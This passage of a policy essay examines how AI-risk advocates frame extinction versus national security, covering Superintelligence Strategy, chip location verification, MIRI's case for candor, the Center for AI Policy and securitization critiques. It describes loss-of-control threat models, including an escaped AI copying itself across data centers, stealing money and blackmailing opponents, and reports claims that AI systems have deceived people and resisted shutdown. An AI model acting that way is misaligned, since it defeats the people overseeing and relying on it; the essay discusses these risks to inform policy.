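Deterrence does not work on terrorists, so the second part of the strategy is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI away from them. The strategy would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with a record of where each one is. A chip can estimate its location by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known points. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, but that is usually enough to identify the country. A chip that crossed a forbidden border could then shut itself down.

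The same part of the strategy covers model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the system and remove its safeguards. The strategy recommends security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but not China, because full protection against a superpower would take years and drive out the many Chinese researchers American companies depend on. For models that the public can use, it calls for identity checks for sensitive work and mandatory government tests of whether the safeguards would stop someone from building a weapon. It favors legal liability over licensing to make developers careful.

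The third part, competitiveness, includes chip factories outside Taiwan, visas for AI scientists, a reliable drone supply, and AI in military command systems. These would give states other ways to compete if they give up the race to superintelligence. Hendrycks said on the podcast that he did not expect companies to halt voluntarily, and that countries could compete over robots, chips and drones instead.

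### Where loss of control fits

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe three ways of losing control of AI, and they assign each to a different part of the strategy:

| Route to loss of control | How it happens | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI research | Automated research outpaces its safeguards | Deterrence: rivals threaten to sabotage the project |
| An unleashed agent | Someone deliberately releases a powerful system without safeguards | Nonproliferation: keep chips and weights away from such people |
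| Gradual erosion | Companies and armies depend on AI so heavily that switching it off costs too much | Competitiveness: better forecasts for leaders, and a legal duty for AI agents to serve their users loyally |

They are blunt about the danger. If people start a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards, they write, losing control is "highly likely and the default". They call the worst outcome "omnicide", the killing of everyone, and the first source they cite is the 2023 extinction statement. They write that Arthur Compton, a leader of the original Manhattan Project, would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and they fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10%.

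*Superintelligence Strategy* criticizes a "doomer outlook" in its conclusion, but the term there means the belief that disaster is certain. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* told its own subscribers that the strategy could "reduce existential threats". Anyone who read the whole paper would know that human extinction is one of its concerns. This is good evidence that security language can be accurate, at least in a long document.

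### What the Action Fund asked the White House for

Policymakers are more likely to see a short document. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, executive director Varun Krovi called the strategy the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI. The first opportunity to implement it came immediately, as the White House was asking the public what to put in its AI Action Plan. More than 8,000 people and organizations replied, according to *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk given before the plan came out.

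The fund summarized its own reply in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*. It used the three parts of the strategy as headings, with nonproliferation first:

- **Nonproliferation:** stronger export controls, mandatory location verification for advanced chips, and possibly a new role for the US AI Safety Institute in enforcing those controls.
- **Deterrence:** more intelligence on foreign AI projects, offensive cyber capabilities, and stronger reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced models.
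- **Competitiveness:** faster chip production at home, easier immigration for AI talent, and secure supplies of drones and robots.

Groups that worry mainly about extinction would support some of these requests, most clearly location verification. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for chips that stop working outside approved borders. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to ban superintelligence, asked for hardware tracking in large data centers in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). AI Futures' *Early US policy priorities for AGI* explains why people who want to slow AI down need the same technology. If the United States and China agreed to a slowdown, each would have to check that the other wasn't secretly training a larger model, which might take chip tracking and an international registry. People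 who want to beat China and people who want a treaty with it can therefore support the same measure for different reasons, as the translation argument predicts.

The request has become more modest as it has moved into policy. When the Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification, it cited an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It assured readers that the technology needed no "kill switches", although its list of priorities favors chips that become unusable in unauthorized countries. The administration's plan was weaker than the bill, calling only for "exploration" of location verification, according to a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

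The organizations also agree on developer reporting. The Future of Life Institute wanted the government to tell companies which security incidents they must always report. ControlAI went further and proposed a license for every very large training run, with a plan for shutting the system down. Reporting is the only request in the fund's summary that applies directly to American AI developers, and the one most relevant to an accident in an American laboratory.

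Faster chip production is much harder to justify by a fear of extinction, because more factories mean more computing power for whoever is trying to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later MIRI proposal, would have countries halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses of AI. A subsidy for chipmaking doesn't serve that goal. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund moved further from it by joining a coalition to make American science "10 times faster by 2030" (*Joining the ASAP Coalition*). The division isn't entirely neat, though, because MIRI's own submission discussed the need to maintain US technological leadership.

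Offensive cyber capabilities are a more complicated case. Someone who feared extinction might want the United States to be able to disable a foreign project that was about to lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that treaties fail without a threat of force. But these capabilities would not protect against an American project that lost control of its AI. ControlAI asked for neither cyber weapons nor more chip factories. It hoped Trump would negotiate "the biggest deal in human history", in which China and other countries would accept American safety standards.

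The two groups both used the language of security, but they also had opposite plans for the US AI Safety Institute less than three months before the Commerce Department renamed it. The Action Fund suggested that the institute might concentrate on export controls, which would have left American developers largely alone. ControlAI wanted to rename it the AI Security Institute and turn it into an independent regulator that could license the most powerful models and refuse American developers permission to train them.

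### Accidents and dangers from one's own side

A threat normally comes from somebody else. Governments can deter a rival and keep weapons from a terrorist, but neither method helps much when a domestic company makes a mistake with its own system. *Superintelligence Strategy* already shows this difficulty, because it relies mainly on the prospect of foreign sabotage to keep Washington from recklessly using AI to build ever more capable AI. It even suggests formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centers.

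An American lobbying group can hardly ask the White House to leave the country's data centers open to Chinese attack. In the fund's summary, deterrence has become something that "the U.S. and its allies" do to "strategic competitors". The summary omits the argument against an American Manhattan Project and doesn't mention losing control of AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to move attention away from winning the race to superintelligence, but the fund wrote of the need to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". This part fails as a translation because the fund changed the request as well as the reason for it, leaving out the part that restrained the United States.

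Gradual erosion of control fits the security frame no better. Hendrycks and his co-authors blame it on competition, because a company that won't let AI make decisions falls behind and an army without AI loses to one that has it. Yet they put their remedies, better forecasts and a duty of loyalty, in the chapter on competitiveness, which also urges states to bring AI into military command. They do insist that humans approve the most serious military decisions, but the remedies still look like weak protection against competitive pressure that the rest of the chapter would increase.

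Supporters of the security approach reply that an uncontrolled AI is itself a threat to the state, whoever built it. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare an escaped system to North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking. Such a system could copy itself between data centers, steal money and blackmail its opponents. A government would then face a hostile force, even if the system had started as an American product. Mark Beall made a similar point in his testimony to Congress.

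The Future of Life Institute took this reply furthest. Jason Van Beek, who wrote its submission, had advised Senate Majority Leader John Thune for 20 years. He put loss of control under a heading about protecting the presidency from losing power to a rival authority or "an out-of-control AI". This was an odd way to describe a danger to everyone, and plainly aimed at the president. But neither the institute nor ControlAI weakened its requests to suit the language. Under that heading, the institute asked for mandatory off-switches for all advanced AI and a moratorium on systems that might escape human control. ControlAI wrote that superintelligence would threaten the "continued existence of the United States" no matter who created it, and asked for a ban.

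Security institutions also have experience with accidents on their own side. Compton's limit applied to an American bomb, and laboratories follow stricter rules for deadlier germs. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite these precedents but propose less for AI. They reject licensing, and they want the government to test whether AI systems could help with weapons, not whether a system shows signs that it might escape its operators' control.

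The reply is therefore a better defense of security language than of the Action Fund's submission. The fund could have told the White House that an American laboratory might lose control of its own AI, and that this would be a national security emergency. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI made that argument to the same office in the same month. They also had to ask the administration to stop American companies from building the most powerful systems they could, which it was much less likely to want to do.

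## The case for naming extinction openly

The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI used security language but still told the White House that AI might escape human control. Some people in the movement consider even this too much of a compromise. They think anyone who expects AI to kill everyone should say so plainly to every audience, because softer language does more harm than good. MIRI holds this position, and its president, Nate Soares, argued for it at length in 2025.

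### MIRI's "watered-down version" complaint

MIRI spent most of its history on technical research. By the start of 2024, its leaders thought this research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. They also thought ChatGPT had made the danger easier to discuss in public. They turned to policy and communications, aiming to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

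The complaint that allied groups dilute their message dates from that change. On May 29, MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that many other organizations were taking a pragmatic, coalition-building approach. She said many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private, but "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message". She named no organization and quoted nobody, so outsiders can't check the claim.

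Duleba gave three reasons for naming extinction openly. Few groups were speaking candidly, so MIRI could fill a gap. Audiences had grown numb to ordinary political talk and could tell when someone was manipulating them. And MIRI was asking for so much that only its full message could motivate the request. She accepted that officials might ignore MIRI or stop inviting its staff "in the short term", but she expected its reputation for candor to survive.

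The first of these reasons doesn't imply that the pragmatists were wrong, since a movement can benefit from both kinds of group. A year later, Soares was less tolerant of the pragmatists.

Candor about extinction can earn some respect and make a disagreement clear without changing a reader's mind. One reader who commented on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* praised its honesty but called a shutdown premature. The reader put the chance of extinction this century below 20%, compared with the 80% or more attributed to several people at MIRI.

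### Soares's argument

Soares published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* in mid-2025. He was about to bring out *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book written with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the post ends by asking readers to order it. Together with his comments under the post and the book's online supplement, it makes an argument in four steps:

1. Listeners copy the speaker's embarrassment. People are good at reading social cues, so an advocate who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone teaches the audience to find the belief shameful.
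2. Substitutes sound evasive. An advocate who privately thinks deepfakes are a side issue will argue about them in ways that don't quite make sense, and listeners will suspect confusion or dishonesty.
3. Policies designed for smaller dangers fall short. Rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism would not stop companies from building superintelligence, although there is some overlap.
4. Advocates misjudge their audience. They feel uncomfortable saying something far from the consensus and mistake that discomfort for evidence that others would react badly.

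In the supplement page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares adds that there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence.

He uses "courage" to mean naming the main problem, and he doesn't object to politeness. An advocate can tell a senator that the two of them don't have to agree to work together where their interests overlap. MIRI's submission to the White House took the same approach.

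The third step depends on accepting MIRI's view of the danger. If only an international halt can prevent extinction, a milder law will fail even if Congress likes it. The other three steps are claims about how people react, and Soares offers evidence for them.

### Dinners, a vetoed bill and book endorsements

Soares's best-known story is about a dinner in late 2024 with an elected official, whom he does not name. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with worries "much bigger than that": AI could improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The story shows that at least one politician was willing to go further than the advocates, but it doesn't show how many others were.

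Soares's second piece of evidence is the veto of SB 1047, the California safety bill. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include stronger rules. One of them, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that this advice was wrong and that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares pointed to Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and to JD Vance, who said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Both treated AI as an ordinary industry facing ordinary regulation, so Soares inferred that the warning about extinction had never reached them. He acknowledges that he and his friend could each interpret the same events to fit what they already believed.

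The endorsements of his book are better evidence, because he describes how he and Yudkowsky collected them. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. The supplement prints six endorsements from people with that background:

| Endorser | Former position | What the endorsement says about the danger |
|---|---|---|
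| Jon Wolfsthal | Special assistant to the president for national security affairs | Finds "compelling" the case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity |
| Fiona Hill | Senior director, National Security Council | Calls the analysis "chilling" and the book a plea to avoid "self-annihilation" |
| Emma Sky | Political adviser to the US commander in Iraq | Credits the authors with "credibility, clarity and conviction" |
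| R.P. Eddy | Director, National Security Council | Calls the book "our warning" but will "keep betting on humanity" |
| Suzanne Spaulding | Under secretary, Department of Homeland Security | Calls the issue "incredibly serious" without predicting an outcome |
| Jack Shanahan | First director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center | Doubts that AI's current path leads to extinction |

Only Wolfsthal clearly accepts the book's main conclusion. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote that his skepticism might be "a failure of imagination" and that the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration. His response supports Soares in one respect, since the blunt title did not drive him away. But it also shows that an official can take drastic proposals seriously without accepting the prediction of extinction, as advocates of security language have argued.

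Soares is fairly open about how selective this evidence is. Cold emails to celebrities got few replies, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it in public. He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of everyone they had asked, but it "devolved into chaos".

A commenter who recommended *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* to other readers called the argument only moderately convincing, because the people collecting the endorsements had probably sought strong quotations rather than representative ones. Someone from the book's side replied that the endorsements would be surprising even if only the best had been picked. That reasonably answers the claim that no security professional would endorse such a book, but it doesn't help estimate how a typical official would react. A former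 official also risks much less by signing than a member of Congress facing an election.

Two other commenters gave evidence from outside MIRI. One had spent about a year at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and had at first expected people who joined for other reasons to accept the extinction risk later. The commenter said PauseAI got no response when it shared its material with a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art, and that campaigns about copyright also drew little attention. This commenter now thinks PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it does. The other commenter had worked on a report written mostly in 2023 and described heavy resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). By 2025, the commenter said, whole government offices took the subject seriously.

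### Objections from other advocates

Some of the sharpest critics shared Soares's worry. Buck, a commenter who had experience explaining AI risk, doubted that many advocates were hiding strong convictions. The people he knew who had worked on SB 1047 would happily say it was ridiculous that AI companies faced no rules to limit extreme risks. He thought the dinner story was evidence of which beliefs officials were open to, but not much evidence of how advocates should express them.

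Soares answered that a phrase such as "mitigate extreme risks" was timid. If a car is heading for a cliff, he wrote, a passenger should shout "stop", not talk about "gravity risks". As a test, he asked whether advocates who talk mainly about AI-assisted biological weapons would still want to deal with those weapons first if the whole world already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal, and he bet that they would not.

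Soares offered that test, which nobody can run, in reply to the objection that many people in Washington really do care about biological weapons. His bet may well be wrong for some of them. The Center for AI Policy, which spoke openly about extinction, listed biological weapons among the three dangers that worried it most.

A larger difficulty is that many advocates are less certain than Soares. One commenter who put the chance of disaster closer to 25% refused to say simply that AI development should stop, because a badly designed halt could make things worse. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists who argued that the Shah's regime had to go and then disliked what replaced it. Soares thinks such people get so absorbed in arguing over whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they forget to say they agree the race is reckless. This is a fair reply to anyone who does agree on that, but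 cautious wording is accurate for someone who is unsure whether a halt would help.

So his argument supports saying what one believes, which for many advocates would be milder than the title of his book. Another commenter, who rejects the book's thesis, endorsed this weaker version of the argument. Someone with that view could say without embarrassment that the existential risk is real and that society should do more about it.

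Buck also warned against treating a belief as obvious when listeners don't find it so, because they may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid, or may hesitate to ask for reasons. Soares agreed that speakers should pay attention to what their listeners believe. He said he had mainly meant that advocates shouldn't let their internal disputes obscure how reckless the situation is, and also that they shouldn't present a widely shared worry as a fringe one. Another commenter said blunt talk might turn a listener against the whole cause.

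The claim that modest bills look suspicious is weaker than it appears. As one reader noted, climate campaigners can demand an end to most carbon emissions and still support subsidies for solar power. In politics, people often accept part of what they want. Buck asked who would have switched to supporting SB 1047 if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares replied that he remembered telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he acknowledged that hindsight might have affected his memory. Buck was therefore judging the bill by the support it could win, and Soares by its effect on public debate.

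They also disagreed about why officials had become more receptive. Buck gave nearly all the credit to improvements in AI. Soares said the reception he got from congressional staff in the summer of 2023 had already persuaded him that the world was ready for a book, and he thought blunt advocates had helped make officials more receptive. His friend from SB 1047, who found the endorsements surprising, thought they showed that courage worked in 2025, but not that it would have worked in 2023. If the friend is right, a group could have been sensible to avoid the word "extinction" in 2023 and mistaken to still avoid it in 2025.

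### The Center for AI Policy in Congress

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried something close to Soares's advice. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023 as a 501(c)(4). In an early recruiting notice, the center said it was "being explicit about extinction risk with policy makers". It wanted the government to have a "stop button for AI", a federal authority that would license advanced systems, monitor the hardware they run on, and shut down development in an emergency.

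In May 2025 CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published a fundraising appeal that described the results. CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices while never employing more than ten people full-time. Many staffers had never heard that AI might be catastrophic. Three offices accepted CAIP's changes to their bills, though none of those bills passed, and several offices invited it to suggest AI safety measures for defense and spending legislation. Green-Lowe acknowledged that Congress grants most groups a meeting or two out of courtesy, but said that senior staff kept coming back to his team for advice. He had an obvious reason to present the record well, and by Washington custom he could not name the three offices. Still, other offices had quoted CAIP in their press releases, so its candor had not stopped them from associating with it publicly.

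CAIP was less blunt about remedies. It published its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The revised bill would require companies to pay for independent audits of their most advanced systems, and a small government office could block the release of any system whose audit was inadequate. The bill kept hardware monitoring and emergency powers, but CAIP did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe wrote that when his team raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research with staffers, the usual result was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while mandatory audits got "respectful interest".

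This is hard to reconcile with the second step of Soares's argument. He expects people to be suspicious when someone warns of a catastrophic danger and then makes a modest request. CAIP gave staffers such a warning and then asked for audits, and by Green-Lowe's account the staffers were interested. Soares's own meetings are compatible with this, because he mostly describes how officials react to the danger, and an official can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still not want to discuss a ban.

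CAIP is also an imperfect test of candor, because it did not rely only on warnings about extinction. It held panels on AI and music, education and national security to meet new staffers, and it argued that its bill would widen America's lead over China by making technology harder to steal. When Green-Lowe criticized reported cuts at the US AI Safety Institute in February 2025, Fortune printed his remarks under the subheading "A gift to China".

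By the time of the appeal, CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month. Donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call in 2024, but CAIP's funding fell by more than half in 2025. Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had turned him down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and MIRI. None gave him specific criticisms of CAIP's work. Some said they had better opportunities, some no longer thought politics was an effective route to AI safety, and some had heard from others that CAIP was a poor use of money. The appeal failed, and in CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* the staff listed the projects they had finished in their "last normal week", including an estimate of what the model bill would cost to implement.

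The center's openness about extinction probably doesn't explain its closure. It had been explicit about the risk from early on, yet it raised money easily in 2024, and MIRI, which also favors plain speaking, was among the funders that later turned it down. Openness may have contributed indirectly. A government relations worker who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that press stories tying advocacy groups to their donors had made federal policy work riskier for prominent funders, and a group that lobbies openly is an easy subject for such stories. Another commenter suspected that some funders' investments in AI companies played a part, but admitted having no firm evidence that this had affected CAIP.

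More ordinary causes fit the timing of CAIP's closure better. CAIP had made hiring mistakes, and most of the founding volunteers left soon after the first professionals arrived. Green-Lowe later said that one founder had lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and that funders had read too much into it. He also argued that funders favored research over advocacy and judged applications without formal criteria. Open Philanthropy has warned against inferring its reasons from a rejection alone. The funders' doubts about CAIP, and about politics in general, explain more than its language does. ControlAI has also briefed legislators on extinction, so efforts to discuss it openly with them did not end with CAIP.

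## The case that new words fail without new policies, or feed an arms race

Nate Soares objected that softer language hides what advocates believe. Other people who worry about advanced AI have more practical objections to security language. Officials may see through it and ignore it, or they may take it so seriously that they spend heavily on a secretive arms race, which would make losing control of AI more likely.

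### Paulus and Saulus

Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on the politics of AI, made the first objection on February 17, 2025, three days after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he began by explaining why advocates had done well in 2023. Few politicians knew much about AI then, and most admitted it. Experts could brief them on a subject they urgently wanted to understand and add their own warnings. His main example was Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who founded the institute after repeated meetings with prominent advocates. Advocates could also choose how to frame their arguments, because nobody had heard them before. They talked to conservatives about national security and to liberals about controlling big technology companies.

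By 2025 politicians had opinions about AI and overestimated how well they understood it. Republicans associated "AI safety" with Joe Biden. An aide could find out with one web search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Leicht thought a clever new framing would usually fail if an official suspected that the other party had wanted the same thing a year earlier.

Leicht borrowed the Bible's story of Saul, the persecutor of Christians who became the apostle Paul. Suppose "Paulus, head of AI security" goes to Congress, argues for limits on open-source AI (models that anyone can download and alter), and warns about loss of control. People will soon notice that he resembles "Saulus, head of AI safety". They will ask him what the difference is, and he can't reply that "security sounds great to Republicans". Leicht accepted that the questions would fade if the new name lasted long enough, but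 many advocates expect dangerous AI within a few years and can't wait that long.

So a group has to change its agenda first and can then use a new name to signal the change. Leicht asked which of their 2023 demands advocates would give up, but he didn't offer a full list. Limits on open-source models and warnings about loss of control are the two that identify Paulus as a safety advocate. Leicht singled out one position for reconsideration, the movement's worry about securitization and races between countries, because a group that objects to security agencies taking over AI will struggle to present itself as a security group. He wrote that adding secure data centers and tougher export controls to the old demands had not worked because agreement with Republicans "has to be bought". He suggested that advocates might even distance themselves from state bills like SB 1047.

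In a May 2025 essay, *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht argued that groups that had asked for regulation for years and suddenly spoke of American supremacy would, if they failed to convince, lose their reputation as neutral experts without gaining the trust that allies enjoy. He cited examples from the responses submitted for the White House's AI Action Plan, and he mocked advocates who called a project "America First" just because it was in America. A conversion that gave up enough to convince Republicans, he wrote, would also alienate Democrats, who might soon be back in power. He listed causes with no natural appeal to the administration, including less adversarial treaties with China and extensive oversight of AI companies, both of which MIRI and ControlAI want.

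Leicht names no official who turned a group away for these reasons, so his objection rests on his general knowledge of politics. It also assumes that officials mind when they recognize an old request. Some may support the request for a new reason, as with location checks on chips. His objection is more persuasive for requests that would restrain American companies, since the word "security" won't persuade an official who opposes those restraints.

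The Center for AI Safety Action Fund meets Leicht's condition better than most groups, since its program differs from the 2023 agenda in substance as well as wording. The second objection applies to groups like this one, which changed what they asked for.

### What securitization means

Less than a month after asking whether advocates should drop their worries about securitization, Leicht explained why he shared them. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he used "securitization" to mean any shift of AI development, or decisions about it, from civilian and commercial control to national security agencies. His scale of such shifts has the Manhattan Project at one end and the internet near the other.

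*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarizes the standard theory of securitization in international relations, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. A person or institution with enough authority tells an audience that something urgently threatens the survival of a thing they value, such as their country, and that the danger justifies measures normal politics would not allow. If the audience agrees, the issue has become a security issue. The theory only explains how people come to treat something as a danger, and does not address whether the danger is real.

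By this definition, the 2023 extinction statement was already an attempt to securitize AI, with all of humanity in danger. Scholars call this macrosecuritization. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, also treats stories about existential risk as "securitising moves". A group that switches from extinction to national security therefore keeps the sense of emergency but changes who needs protection. It usually also changes who the enemy is, because the United States, unlike humanity as a whole, has foreign rivals.

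### How threat talk could make AI more dangerous

Once officials accept that the danger comes from China, they are likely to hand AI to the institutions that deal with enemies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect states that do this to militarize AI, because the advantage could be enormous, and to keep increasing their spending on the race. Each side then has less reason to be careful or to trust an agreement. In the worst case, a country might attack a rival's data centers before the rival finished a decisive system. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of similar attacks to keep the peace.

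Secrecy would make mistakes harder to correct. Leicht points out that a government can dismiss outside experts by saying they don't know what its classified systems can do. It can also declare the balance of risks and benefits a security matter and stop explaining its decisions to the public. Advocates who had helped bring this about would need security clearances to take part in the debate. He also thinks the change would be very hard to undo, because by then the Pentagon would have an AI budget and companies would have contracts to defend.

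People who want no rules at all can use the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that officials who equate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because every rule becomes a question of national survival. Amazon had already used such language in its reply on the AI Action Plan, telling the government that national security was "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets".

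Leicht gives an example from May 2025, when the Trump administration scrapped Biden's "diffusion framework", a set of limits on chip exports, so it could sell large quantities of chips to the Middle East. Most AI policy groups would have advised against this. But the administration said it had to win the AI race, which the groups had been saying for months. Leicht argues that the groups helped make this excuse sound normal, though he doesn't claim they caused the decision.

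The best-known example of the language these critics fear is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence was a matter of national security and that America had to lead. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that the essay identifies the "free world" as the thing to protect and rivals such as China as the threat, and they note that Aschenbrenner also founded an AI investment firm. He also worried about losing control of superintelligence, and he thought a lead of a year or two would give America time to make its systems safe.

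That plan requires a government to win a race and then choose to slow down. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and it continued after Germany surrendered. A 2023 dissertation by Nathan Sears, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite, looked at earlier attempts to get states to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity, including the effort to put atomic energy under international control. Sears concluded that most failures happened because great powers put their own security and rivalries first.

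### A study of 25 texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also tried to measure the difference between kinds of security language. They collected 25 "speech acts", meaning documents and public statements from US government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They then interpreted the results with a distinction from earlier research:

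| Kind of language | What the speaker describes | What it justifies | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based | Direct harm to the survival of something valued, often from a named enemy | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, 2019 |
| Risk-based | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 |
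| Normal politics | A problem that governments can manage | Trade-offs with other goals | A State Department statement, 2024 |

The commission's report mentions China 696 times. About 11% of the codes applied to it concerned militarization and 3% concerned regulation, compared with about 2% for militarization and 20% for regulation in Biden's order. In the whole collection, "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once, while "catastrophic" appeared with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization". This might give an advocate who wants rules for AI companies some reason to keep talking about catastrophe.

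These counts fit the claim that threat-based language accompanies military policies and risk-based language accompanies regulation, but they don't show that the language produced the policies. A commission on national security writes about military matters because that is its job, and the authors think an institution's mandate explains much of the difference. They also found that most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they considered the evidence inconclusive. The collection is small, the authors chose the texts, and the only news outlets included are CNN and *The New York Times*. They submitted the article in November 2024, before Trump returned to office. Their employer, the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, supported the research, and its name suggests some sympathy for the global view.

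The paper concludes that AI should be managed through ordinary regulation where possible, but its discussion is more favorable to national security language. A government that fears AI-designed diseases as a threat to its own people may require safeguards that protect everyone. Making American companies guard their models against Chinese theft also keeps those models from terrorists. The United States gave up its biological weapons program out of self-interest, and an international ban followed. The paper argues that the results depend more on which threat a speaker describes and which measures follow than on whether the speaker wants to protect a nation or humanity. Fear of AI itself can lead to cooperation, but fear of falling behind a rival probably won't.

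This is a better guide for advocates than a blanket warning against security language. By this standard, the Action Fund's support for chip tracking looks useful, but its appeal to stay ahead in the race looks harmful.

The paper points out that Biden's requirement for companies to report on their largest models resembled ordinary rules for aircraft and medicines, so it could be justified without declaring an emergency. But the paper argues that a government would probably need to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of ability. MIRI and ControlAI want controls at least that strong, so they can hardly avoid asking for exceptional measures, even if they argue for humanity's security over the nation's.

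### The pilot and the aircraft

Security language can also narrow the list of dangers that officials try to prevent. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published the day Britain renamed its institute, explained that people talk about safety when something might fail by itself, such as a reactor or an aircraft, and about security when they expect an attack. Every danger on the British institute's new list had a human perpetrator.

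The center compared a focus on misuse alone to worrying about who is flying an airplane while ignoring whether the airplane is safe. An AI system that malfunctions while running a power grid, a water supply or a financial market could do enormous damage without any attack. Background checks on users also wouldn't prevent AI systems from strategically deceiving people or resisting being shut down, both of which, the center pointed out, had already happened.

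The center said American policymakers could copy the British name, provided that the US institute kept working on both misuse and faults in the systems themselves. The fear turned out to be partly wrong in Britain, where the renamed institute continued to fund research into keeping AI under human control. The Action Fund's recommendations to the White House look worse by comparison, because they said little about whether American systems were safe.

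In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that the damage has already spread to military engineering. Both are researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, and are outsiders to the AI safety movement. They regard existential risk as speculative and blame AI safety organizations as well as companies.

Their argument begins with how engineers decide whether a dangerous machine is safe enough. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop the method for nuclear power. Society first decides how much risk it will accept. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers must then show with evidence that a particular system meets the limit in a particular use. On one standard scale, the strictest level allows a safety function to fail at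 most once in 10,000 times it is needed.

Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that companies and safety groups filled the gap with claims that America must stay ahead of China and that future AI might cause a catastrophe. The first claim makes ordinary testing look like an unacceptable delay. The second shifts attention to what a model might be able to do in general, when an army needs to know whether it can reliably do one job. Companies promise that their models won't cause "large-scale catastrophe" but don't quantify that promise. They also use established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" for much looser procedures, so a military buyer may believe that a system has passed tests that were never run.

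Khlaaf and West cite the example of Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate AI models for defense. It studied the models' general capabilities, and the Pentagon then created a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also find it ironic that JD Vance's Paris speech praised reliable power plants while dismissing worries about safety, since power plants are reliable largely because engineers spent decades worrying about it.

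This argument is more convincing about standards than about who weakened them. Khlaaf and West mostly criticize documents from AI companies, and they don't show that a warning about extinction ever led an army to accept a worse system. They also treat people who want to win the AI race and people who want to stop it as part of the same problem. Their confidence that uncontrolled AI is only speculation is harder to justify now. But an unreliable targeting system can kill people whether or not superintelligence is near, and a lobbyist who tells the Pentagon to adopt AI faster makes such deaths more likely.

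### Whether governments would have done it anyway

An advocate of security language can reply that governments would have treated such a powerful technology as a security matter anyway. The United States was controlling chip exports before ChatGPT was released. If safety groups refuse to use security language, they leave the subject to people who care less about losing control of AI.

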